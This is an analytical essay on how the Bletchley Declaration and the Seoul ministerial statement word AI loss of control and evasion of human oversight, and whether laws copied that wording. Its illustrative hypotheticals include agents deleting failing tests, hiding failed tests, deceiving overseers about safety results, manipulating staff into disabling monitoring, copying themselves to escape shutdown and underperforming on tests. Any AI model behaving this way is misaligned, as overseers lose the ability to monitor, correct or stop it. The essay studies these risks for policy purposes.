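# Control and human oversight in the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, and the reuse of their wording in law

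## What are the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement?

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement are short political texts in which governments describe their concerns about the most capable artificial intelligence and their hopes for addressing them together. Government representatives agreed the Declaration at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and ministers adopted the statement in Seoul six months later. Most of the content concerns cooperation, research, innovation and a fair spread of AI's benefits. Each text also briefly discusses AI systems escaping human control, and similar wording has since appeared in laws and bills on both sides of the Atlantic. In at least one case the match is exact. People tend to assume that legislators took the wording from the summits, but in other cases the similarity could easily have a different explanation.

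### Who adopted them

Britain convened the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 people attending from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The official text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined later, on 23 October 2024. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the Declaration as the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI.

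South Korea and Britain co-chaired the follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the second day, ministers adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), whose opening paragraph lists 27 countries and a representative of the EU. Twenty-five of those countries are also listed in the Bletchley Declaration. China, Brazil and Ireland are missing from the Seoul list, and Mexico and New Zealand are new. Ireland's absence probably matters least, since it belongs to the EU, which took part in its own name.

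China is notably absent from the signatories of the Seoul ministerial statement. Chinese officials came to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussions on safety, according to the UK Government's press release that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The release does not explain why China did not sign. Later accounts can be unclear about what happened. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, states that China refrained from signing "the Seoul Declaration". That is true, but the Declaration is a different document, backed by only ten countries, and most of the countries at Bletchley did not sign it either.

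### The other documents from Seoul

At least five texts came out of the Seoul summit, and their names are easy to mix up. On 21 May a small group of leaders adopted the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They annexed to it the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which covers joint work among the public institutes that test AI models. Companies also made promises, and the best known are in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A group of Korean and global technology firms adopted a voluntary Seoul AI Business Pledge, which is mentioned in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) but has received little attention elsewhere.

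| Document | Date | Who made it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals; compatible national rules |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same leaders | Shared safety science; ambition for an international network |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, with more by February 2025 | Published safety frameworks and risk thresholds |
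| Seoul AI Business Pledge | During the summit | Korean and global technology companies | Voluntary company commitments |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries, and the EU | Severe risks, including models that evade human oversight; innovation; inclusivity |

Only the ministerial statement has the passage about models evading human oversight. The leaders' Seoul Declaration contains nothing like it, so crediting the passage to that Declaration is a mistake.

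The company commitments are in one respect the firmest of the five, because the companies promised more specific conduct than ministers did. They promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models and to say which severe risks they would consider intolerable. In the most extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to a UK Government press release on the commitments. The commitments also make influence harder to trace, because a law that requires developers to publish a safety framework may draw on them rather than on anything the ministers agreed.

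### Political weight without legal force

Neither text is legally binding. Neither has a clause stating this, so the conclusion rests on how the governments wrote them. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts on the development of international law, is drafting guidance on such documents. Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that, under the approach so far, the participants' intention is decisive, and where they have not stated it, a reader assesses the elements of the document as a whole, case by case.

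Wording is one such element, and treaty lawyers have firm habits about it. Hill (2024), in *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, a set of slides by a consultant to the British foreign ministry, says that treaties have "parties" with "obligations" who "shall" do things, while non-binding texts have "participants" with "commitments" who "will" do them. Hill also advises drafters to write the provisions of non-binding texts as expressions of intent. *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, by US State Department lawyers, similarly tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to prefer phrases such as "intend to". Unlike Hill, it also advises caution about "will", because in American usage the word can still signal a binding promise.

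By this measure, the summit texts are clearly not binding. Neither uses the word "shall". Governments "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage" in the Bletchley text, while ministers mostly "recognize" and "plan to" in the Seoul text. Neither text has a date of entry into force or a procedure for disputes, and the Bletchley list is headed "countries represented", not parties. Governments at Bletchley also acknowledged that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks.

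The commitments are as vague as the verbs. Under the federal regulations that American officials use to decide whether a document counts as an international agreement, eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), vague promises with no objective test of performance usually reflect an intent not to be bound. The regulations give the example of a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". The Bletchley resolve to support an inclusive network of scientific research is similar. The British government slightly overstated the Seoul statement in its press release, where it said countries were agreeing to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement, ministers plan to collaborate on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals".

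Such wide agreement was possible partly because the two texts are not binding. According to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the research programme K4DD, non-binding texts attract participants more easily because they are quicker to adopt and have no built-in penalty for non-compliance.

The two texts matter to people drafting statutes mainly because they supply wording. A legislator writing about a risk that no earlier statute covers has to call it something, and a phrase that 28 governments have already accepted is less likely to be disputed than a new one, especially in a legislature whose own government was among the 28. There are precedents for this kind of reuse. Governments inside and outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have adopted its non-binding definition of AI. The lawyer Marco Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces requirements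 in the EU's AI Act back to ethics guidelines that an expert group drew up in 2019, and finds a similar history behind the Council of Europe's convention on AI. At Bletchley, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing too.

This shows that non-binding text can become binding law, but not that the summit texts did. Pasqua's examples do not include the summits. Velasco and colleagues do claim that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits, but they give the claim one sentence, in a memo arguing that the summits should continue. The claim may well be right, but a code can build on a commitment without repeating the wording of the text that contained it.

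### Frontier AI, alignment, oversight and control

Four terms recur in these texts and in the laws that resemble them.

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, that match or exceed the most advanced models of their day. The model behind a leading chatbot is frontier AI when it is released, but a program that only reads chest X-rays normally is not. At Bletchley, governments also included some narrow systems with harmful capabilities. The models that meet the definition change as the technology improves, so the best model of November 2023 is far behind the frontier in late 2026. This works for a declaration but is awkward for a statute, because a company needs to know in advance whether the law covers its model.

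*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests. No test now fails, so in a narrow sense the agent did as it was told, but its behaviour was misaligned because the programmer wanted working software.

*Human oversight* is people's ability to watch, understand, correct and stop an AI system. A pharmacist who reviews doses recommended by software exercises oversight if she can see the reasons, change the dose and switch the software off. If she has only four seconds per prescription and a single button marked "accept", she is still part of the process but exercises hardly any oversight. Ministers at Seoul wrote of "meaningful" human oversight, presumably to exclude cases like this.

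*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might shut down a misbehaving agent and then discover copies of it running on rented computers for which nobody at the company has the password. According to the chair's summary, participants at Bletchley thought loss of control was particularly pressing, along with misuse and sudden leaps in capability. The Declaration uses the phrase "issues of control" rather than "loss of control".

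Misalignment, loss of control and misuse can each occur without the others. The deleted tests are a case of misalignment without loss of control, since the programmer can notice, restore the files and try again. Control can also fail when alignment is fine. For example, a trading program might do exactly what its designers wanted, but so fast that nobody can stop it before the money is gone. A criminal who gets an obedient model to write a computer virus is *misusing* it, which need not involve either problem. Two laws that both appear to be about "control" can therefore cover different events.

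### How to tell borrowing from resemblance

Four questions help to decide whether a legislator took wording from a summit text, though none is enough alone: whether the wording matches verbatim, whether the law expressly cites the summit text, which text came first, and whether both could have drawn on the same earlier source.

A search for reused wording naturally starts with verbatim matches, and political scientists have automated it. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used an algorithm to find similar sequences of text in bills from American state legislatures, and used the overlap to measure how similar the underlying proposals were. Longer and more unusual matches are stronger evidence of borrowing. A phrase as common as "artificial intelligence system" is too generic to count. String matching can miss borrowing when a drafter reorders or paraphrases a sentence,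 and human judgment can catch some of these cases. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) presents a set of 4,721 pairs of legislative passages, labelled by people in five classes, and models trained on it.

An express citation is better evidence when there is one. A legislator might name Bletchley in the bill, its findings or a committee report. But most legislators do not cite sources in their bills, so the absence of a citation proves little. A citation can also mislead, because a sponsor may mention a famous summit for prestige but take the definitions from somewhere else.

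Wording drafted before 22 May 2024, when the Seoul statement was published, cannot have been copied from the published version. A later date shows only that copying was possible. The relevant date is that of the first draft containing the phrase, not the date the law passed, because a legislator may introduce a bill in February, before a summit, and amend it in August, after one. Officials from governments that helped negotiate a summit text may also have known the wording before it was published.

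A common ancestor is an earlier document that both texts drew on, so neither had to copy the other. Common ancestors can mislead people who study legislation. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used nearly 1,000 leaked legislative proposals from a single business lobbying group. If two states enact the same paragraph from such a proposal a year apart, someone who hasn't seen the proposal will naturally conclude that the later state copied the earlier one. Many documents published shortly before the Bletchley summit could be common ancestors. The British government published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, and seven leading AI companies had published their safety policies by 27 October. Many of the people who later advised legislators could have read these documents.

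Wording alone can't show whether a law copied a declaration. In an invented example, governments at a summit declare, "Advanced AI systems may escape human control." A year later a legislator writes, "A developer shall report any incident in which an advanced AI system escapes human control." The legislator may have copied the declaration, since the dates fit, the subject is the same and most of the summit's words appear in the bill. But these are ordinary words for the idea, so the two drafters could have chosen them independently. Both could also have drawn on the same research paper from three years before the bill.

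Suppose a law and a summit statement both contained the phrase "unlooked-for departures from the guidance of persons". Coincidence would not be a serious explanation. Either the legislator copied the statement or both drafters copied something older. We could find out which by searching for the phrase in documents from before the summit.

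## What did the Bletchley Declaration mean by "unintended issues of control"?

The phrase most likely means that a highly capable AI system might behave in ways its makers did not want and could not easily correct. Governments did not define it, so this is partly a guess. A British draft from about two weeks before the summit warned more specifically of AI systems that might try to gain influence at people's expense. That warning was replaced by "unintended issues of control", which is arguably broad enough to cover a badly designed hiring tool.

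### The two passages

The Bletchley Declaration discusses control in two sentences of its fourth paragraph, which is about frontier AI. It states that "substantial risks may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes these issues partly to the fact that people do not fully understand the models' capabilities, which are therefore hard to predict.

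In the seventh paragraph, governments encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". The previous sentence is about developers of frontier AI, so governments presumably had those developers in mind.

The seventh paragraph omits the words about intent, probably just for brevity. Read literally, though, the shorter phrase is broader. If somebody deliberately builds an AI system to escape everyone's control, the result is an issue of control but hardly an unintended one. Under the fourth paragraph, this case would have to count as misuse, whereas under the seventh it could count as either misuse or an issue of control.

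### Whose control, and whose intent?

The Bletchley Declaration does not specify who might lose control. Its wording could cover cases where a company cannot stop its own AI agent, a hospital cannot override software it bought, or humanity cannot take back decisions it has handed to machines. An engineer might fix the first problem in an afternoon, but the last may be impossible to fix.

"Human intent" has the same problem. Suppose an employer tells an AI agent to cut the cost of hiring, and the agent starts rejecting everyone over fifty. The developer did not intend this and the applicants would object, but the employer may not mind. Whether the agent is aligned therefore depends on whose intent counts. Before the summit, British officials usually wrote of "our values and intentions", which is hardly more precise but does suggest that the intentions should be decent. Governments with very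 different values could probably accept "human intent" more easily. That may be why "values" disappeared, but I know of no direct evidence for it.

The vaguest word is "issues". It covers both a lift whose doors open between floors and an AI system that disables its own off switch. The lift is a faulty product that does nothing to hinder its repair, so ordinary testing and recalls are a reasonable remedy. Those remedies could fail for a system that resists correction, because it might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. "Unintended" fits both cases, since developers normally intend neither. "Alignment" fits the off switch case slightly better, because people mostly use the word for what an AI system is trying to do, but British officials also used it for more ordinary failures, such as biased software.

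The words "relating to alignment" may also exclude some issues of control. The trading program that nobody can stop in time is out of control without being misaligned, so a strict reader could say that the phrase does not cover it. A generous reader could say that it does, because the designers also intended to be able to stop the program.

### Human oversight is in a different paragraph

The Declaration does mention "appropriate human oversight", but in its third paragraph, in a list of general principles that also includes fairness, privacy, ethics and bias mitigation. That paragraph covers AI of all kinds, including its use in housing, employment and justice. A natural example of such oversight is an official checking a computer's decision to refuse somebody a benefit. The phrase "unintended issues of control" appears in a different paragraph, so citing the Declaration as a warning about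 models escaping human oversight combines two passages that governments kept separate.

Just after the sentence on control, the Bletchley Declaration names the areas that worried governments most: cybersecurity, biotechnology, and disinformation, a risk that frontier AI might amplify. These fit misuse better than loss of control. A criminal might use a model to write malware, for example. Control could also fail in these areas, for example if a hacking agent spread further than its operator had planned, but the Declaration gives no example of an issue of control.

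The Bletchley Declaration does not mention systems that resist shutdown, copy themselves, deceive their overseers or take over. Its third paragraph refers to "deceptive content", but this means material such as fake videos, not a model that hides its behaviour from its testers. The closest the declaration comes to warning of a takeover is a sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Since "deliberate" matches misuse, "unintentional" presumably includes failures of control.

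An early commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that governments had not alluded to AI takeover and graded the wording "maybe B+". British officials have since been more explicit. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, spoke of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

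### The leaked draft

The best evidence of the phrase's origin is a draft dated 16 October 2023. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable...* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted several passages from a copy that Bloomberg had seen.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the risks | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
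| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse" | "potential intentional misuse" |
| Control | "issues of control", including AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Frontier systems | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

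The final passage is clearly an edited version of the draft. It even keeps the draft's awkward grammar, in which the issues "are in part because" people do not fully understand the capabilities. Most of the edits soften the wording. "Dangerous" became "harmful" or "significant", misuse and control were no longer called the "most significant" risks, and "may" was added.

The control clause changed the most, becoming less vivid but broader. The draft was about AI systems that seek influence. The final phrase also covers failures in which no system seeks anything, so governments could agree to it without taking a position on whether an AI system can want power.

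All of this depends on one leaked copy. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) contains the same passage, but the newspaper took it from Bloomberg's copy, so it is not independent confirmation. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, and if they did, the clause changed within nine days.

### Who wrote the final phrase?

We do not know. The public evidence does not identify a person, or even a government.

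British officials are the most likely source of the wording. They were running the negotiation and had been describing loss of control in similar terms for weeks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), which set the scope of the meeting, named two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, and linked the second to advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, gave almost the same explanation in an interview, *What does the future of AI look like?* If a delegation objected to the clause about AI systems seeking influence, this wording was an obvious replacement for the British to offer.

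But other governments had ample opportunity to suggest wording. Rishi Sunak's advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States to work on the text, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, which drew on reporting by The Guardian. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted the agreed approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation, including its attention to advanced systems and loss of control. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the summit about the "unintended harms" of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). I would give Wu's remark little weight, because "unintended" is an ordinary word and he spoke after the text was finished.

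### The British discussion paper

The UK government's discussion paper of 25 October, *Frontier AI*, was meant as a resource for the summit. Its section on loss of control says some experts worry that future systems will "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The leaked draft contains the same ten-word phrase, which is very unlikely to be chance. The draft is nine days older than the paper, so the phrase cannot have been copied from the published version. Both texts probably came from the same officials or the same working notes.

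The paper is therefore a good guide to what the British had in mind, and they had two different things in mind.

Gradual loss of control begins when people hand over decisions. Organisations give work to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, and users trust them more than they should. Over time the economy comes to depend on them, and taking decisions back becomes expensive and risky. This can happen without any AI system resisting human control. Officials compared it to climate change, since many people might see it happening and still find it hard to stop. They thought society could drift against its long-term interests without any developer intending it.

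On the active route, an AI system itself works to reduce human control. Officials wrote that this requires two things:

- *A disposition to reduce control.* A bad actor might give the system such a goal, for instance by telling it to preserve itself. Or the system might have unintended goals that happen to be easier to achieve when people cannot interfere.
- *The capability to succeed despite countermeasures.* Officials discussed manipulation, cyberattacks, and autonomous replication and adaptation. On manipulation, they cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and many later shifted towards the model's opinion.

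Before the summit, officials had judged that no AI system in 2023 could replicate and adapt on its own, although agents could do some of the relevant tasks. The Declaration does not mention replication, but this was not because officials were unaware of it.

The draft communiqué described only the active route. "Unintended issues of control" fits both, and in some ways it fits the gradual one better.

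Controversy is a more plausible reason for the change. Officials acknowledged in the paper that many experts considered loss of control very unlikely, and they called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It would have been odd for Britain to ask 27 other countries to rank a risk it had described that way among the most significant. Such caveats also tend to get lost. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded a company that works on alignment, said the government had made "the bold claim that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity". A diplomat could reasonably want to avoid headlines like that.

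The paper is a limited guide to the Declaration. By its own account, it was not government policy, even in Britain. Eight outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, commented on it without endorsing it, and the other governments at Bletchley did not adopt it. The phrases "issues of control" and "human intent" do not appear in its section on loss of control. Its glossary defines alignment as a process of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour in line with "human values and intentions", which is close to the Declaration's wording but not the same.

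Elsewhere in the paper, officials wrote that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the developers did not intend it. On that view, software that unfairly marks down women's job applications is misaligned. It is debatable whether this is also an issue of control, since the employer can switch the software off but may not know there is any reason to.

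### What participants discussed at the summit

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) covers eight roundtables held on 1 November. It shows what attendees thought "control" was about, but the discussions cannot be the source of the Declaration's wording, because the Declaration was already finished when they took place.

Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Participants thought that the AI systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control, since they needed human prompts and generally failed at long plans, but AI agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Participants were unsure whether anyone could ever build systems that would "substantially evade human oversight and control", but they thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. They suggested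 that restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. They also worried about overreliance on AI systems, and thought there were some decisions these systems should not make.

At another roundtable, which Britain's chief scientific adviser Angela McLean chaired, the summary includes the line "We need to add non-removable off switches."

Shutdown, evasion and a possible pause all came up on the day governments released a declaration that mentions none of them. The simplest explanation is that the chair's notes, unlike the declaration, did not need 28 governments to sign them. Britain published the notes as chair of the summit, not as a statement of its own policy.

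### Was the wording too weak?

Many experts thought the Declaration did too little. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Robert Trager of Oxford University said that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which was "very likely to be insufficient", and had fallen somewhat behind a recent US executive order. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey regretted the lack of binding arrangements. An article for the Lowy Institute, *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, dismissed the outcome as "commonplace platitudes".

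These complaints are mostly about legal force, and a more vivid control clause would not have answered them. Governments could have kept the line about AI systems seeking influence without promising anything. The forum commenter who complained that takeover wasn't mentioned was fairly objecting to the wording itself.

The usual reply is that a first agreement between rivals was bound to be thin. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) made this argument on the day. A more specific statement on testing AI models, agreed on the second day of the summit, supports it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments and companies behind that statement, including only ten countries and the EU, but not China. We can't know whether the October wording would have lost signatures, but Britain probably had to choose between a sharper text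 and a longer list of signatories.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of the Declaration, but less convincing as a defence of copying its words into law. Diplomats can leave "issues" undefined because nobody will be fined under the Declaration, as they could be under a law.

### Did it distract from present harms?

Other critics thought governments were worrying about the wrong systems. Elena Simperl of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that the emphasis on frontier models neglected AI systems that had been in use for a decade and were "already doing real harms". Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought the Declaration focused more on the distant risks of artificial general intelligence than on biased results and election deepfakes, which Cohn considered more urgent. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) records similar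 concerns about bias, jobs and disinformation from people the government consulted before the summit.

Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London read the same text and was pleased that attention had moved away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Cohn and Faisal are unlikely both to be right unless the text is vague enough for each reader to find a different emphasis in it. The governments did not mention artificial general intelligence, and the phrase "unintended issues of control" does not depend on it.

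Defenders of the summit had several answers. In the Declaration, governments called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation "critically important". British officials argued that the OECD, the Council of Europe and other bodies were already working on these problems, and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would also look at bias and disinformation. Armstrong argued that present harms are a preview of later ones, because in both cases an AI system does something people did not want.

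The critics still have a point about priorities. The Declaration recognises present harms in one paragraph, but the agenda at its end is for "addressing frontier AI risk". In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the agreement on frontier risks but warned that it must not detract from work on harms to vulnerable people today, which I think is about the right balance. Ó hÉigeartaigh also remarked that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined", a description that fits the Declaration fairly well too.

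### How much was China's signature worth?

Some people cared more about who signed the declaration than about its text. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the consensus "tremendously heartening" because the countries that agreed ranged from Kenya to the United States and China. Analysts Sim interviewed for *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* hoped that AI could help steady relations between the two countries. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged Britain's decision to invite China "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

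A country can sign a vague text without committing to much. China and the United States could both agree that AI should follow human intent while disagreeing about whose intent it should follow. Cooperation at the summit was also limited. Meyer reported that Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions. Wu did attend closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, but this was not public at the time.

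By signing, China still accepted in writing that control of frontier AI is a proper subject for international cooperation, and other governments could hold it to that in later talks. We can infer much less from the signature about whether Chinese officials thought an AI system might one day resist being switched off, because signing the Declaration did not require anyone to answer that question.

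## What did the Seoul statement add about evading oversight and replicating?

Governments at Bletchley wrote of "issues of control" without giving an example. Six months later, in paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul ministerial statement, ministers gave the example of a model evading human oversight. They listed three ways it might do this, including copying itself without permission. They also said that both a model's ability and its tendency to behave this way could pose risks. Hardly any of the wording was new. Researchers, AI companies and the G7 had used close equivalents in 2023, as had President Biden in an executive order he signed two days before governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration.

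### What ministers wrote

In paragraph 1.4 of the AI Seoul Summit statement, ministers recognized that severe risks "could be posed" by a model's potential "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They named three ways a model could do this: "safeguard circumvention", "manipulation and deception", and "autonomous replication and adaptation" carried out "without explicit human approval or permission". They also said more evidence was needed about frontier AI with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, and acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems.

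The Seoul wording is more specific than Bletchley's, and narrower. It covers only active loss of control, in which an AI system does something that stops people from watching or correcting it. It leaves out malfunctions such as a lift whose doors open between floors, which is arguably an issue of control but involves no evasion. It also leaves out the gradual loss of control that British officials described before Bletchley, in which an economy slowly comes to depend on AI systems. In this respect, ministers at Seoul returned to the idea in the leaked draft of October 2023 that AI systems might try to reduce human control.

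It is unclear why governments accepted in May what they had dropped in the autumn. Apart from China, the signatories were nearly the same, so the change in membership explains it only if one of the few absentees had objected. The new wording may also have been easier to accept. Ministers had to agree only that an AI system might be able or inclined to do certain things, which researchers can at least try to test, and not that it can "seek" influence.

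In paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement, ministers also linked human oversight to the control of frontier AI by describing oversight as something a frontier model might evade. The two topics are in separate paragraphs of the UK Government's text of the Bletchley Declaration, so the Seoul statement is the summit text to cite on models escaping oversight.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do when it can. Suppose two models are equally able to copy themselves to a rented server. When the operator announces a shutdown, the first finishes its work and stops, while the second copies itself before the deadline. Only the second has a propensity to copy itself, but both would get the same score if researchers asked them to do it.

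A year before Seoul, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing capability and propensity separately. "Dangerous capability evaluations" would measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations" would measure whether it had "the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities". In an alignment evaluation, testers might check, for instance, whether the model resists being shut down or pursues long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it.

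Ministers joined "capability" and "propensity" with "or". In a footnote on deception in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worried about systems that develop "the ability and the propensity" to deceive their users. Read literally, the Seoul wording also covers a model that could evade oversight but never tries, and one that keeps trying but lacks the ability to succeed.

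It makes sense to include the first of these. Shevlane and colleagues advised treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. A criminal could misuse a model that has no harmful motive of its own, or the developer could have missed a fault in its training. It is harder to call the incompetent model a severe risk, but a clumsy escape attempt is a good reason to worry about the model's more capable successor, so ministers may have been right to include it.

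Propensity is hard to measure. Shevlane and colleagues listed "situational awareness" as a dangerous capability, which includes telling whether one is being tested or used for real. A model with this capability could hide its propensities from its testers. But a rule based on capability alone would cover many harmless models. For example, any model that writes good spy fiction has much of the skill it would need to deceive a supervisor, and hardly anyone would want to ban it for that.

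Ministers did not mention propensity consistently. In paragraph 1.2 they listed "capabilities, limitations and propensities" as things to consider when assessing a model, but at the end of the statement, where they promised to work on risk thresholds, they mentioned only capabilities. The UK Government's press release that day referred to AI's "ability to evade human oversight", and The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) referred to its "ability to dodge human control". People who read only this coverage would not have known that ministers had mentioned propensity.

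### Three ways to evade oversight

*Safeguard circumvention* means getting around the measures that limit what a model can do. For example, an agent circumvents a safeguard if it lacks access to a company's customer records but gets into them with an engineer's password it found in an old file.

Governments had used similar words before, but about people. In July 2023 the White House published *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a set of promises that seven AI companies had made to the American government. One was to share information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards", without specifying whose attempts. The G7 countries later adapted the line in their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, where it became "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". In the OECD principles on which the code builds, "AI actors"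 means the people and organisations involved with an AI system, not the models themselves. In the Seoul statement the model gets around the safeguard, so the similar wording is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks.

Shevlane and colleagues listed manipulation and deception separately, though the two are closely related. Deception involves making people believe something false and keeping track of what to withhold so that they go on believing it. For example, a model that reports a failed safety test as a success is deceiving its overseers. Manipulation involves getting people to do things they otherwise would not do. A model that persuades a tired employee to switch off the monitoring may be manipulating him without lying.

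*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, the most technical of the three, means that a model copies itself to other computers, keeps itself running and deals with obstacles without human help. Copying is a way of evading oversight because people can't watch or switch off a copy they don't know about. Ministers introduced the three routes with "including", so there could be others. A model that deliberately does badly on a test to seem less capable would probably count as deceptive, but the statement would cover it even if it didn't.

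### Without explicit human approval or permission

The condition about approval most naturally applies only to replication. It is needed there because copying software is usually harmless. For example, developers run thousands of copies of a popular chatbot to keep up with demand. The condition makes less sense for deception, although researchers sometimes ask a model to deceive them in tests.

"Explicit" probably excludes implied permission. For example, a user might give an agent a cloud computing account and tell it to do whatever is necessary to finish a job. If the agent then rents ten more machines and starts a copy of itself on each, the user has arguably given implied permission for the copies but has not explicitly approved them.

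A bigger problem is that ministers did not say whose approval counts. A criminal who steals a model and orders it to spread across the internet has approved the copying, so the third route, read literally, does not cover this case, even though the result could be at least as dangerous as an unapproved escape. Ministers did mention preventing misuse in the next sentence. But a legislator who copied only the phrase about approval would leave this case out, and would do better to specify the approval of the developer or the lawful operator.

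### How chemical and biological weapons differ

Paragraph 1.3 covers the risk that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, for example by guiding a terrorist group through a difficult step in producing nerve gas. In paragraph 1.4, the model can cause trouble without any malicious person being involved.

Ministers probably left propensity out of 1.3 because a terrorist already intends harm, so what matters most is what the model can do for him. Propensity still matters, since a model that reliably refuses to discuss nerve gas is safer than one that answers, but people who want such answers look for ways around a refusal.

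Ministers also cited the two conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons, along with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which has required states since 2004 to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. The terms "non-state actors" and "means of delivery" in paragraph 1.3 are stock phrases from that resolution. No comparable treaty covered AI models escaping oversight, and ministers cited no law in paragraph 1.4, so they had to take its vocabulary from elsewhere.

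The word "meaningfully" also suggests a minimum that a model does not meet if it only repeats what is in a school chemistry book. There is no such minimum for evasion. A coding agent that hides one failed test from a programmer has evaded human oversight in a small way, and only the requirement that the resulting risk be "severe" excludes it from 1.4.

Ministers used the hedges "could be posed" and "potential" in the paragraphs on both weapons and evasion, so they committed themselves no further on one than on the other. They mentioned "gathering further empirical data" only for evasion, presumably because they thought the existing evidence was thin. After the summit, OpenAI published one reassuring result. Its model GPT-4o scored 0% on autonomous replication and adaptation tasks in 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. That result doesn't show what the models of late 2026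 can do.

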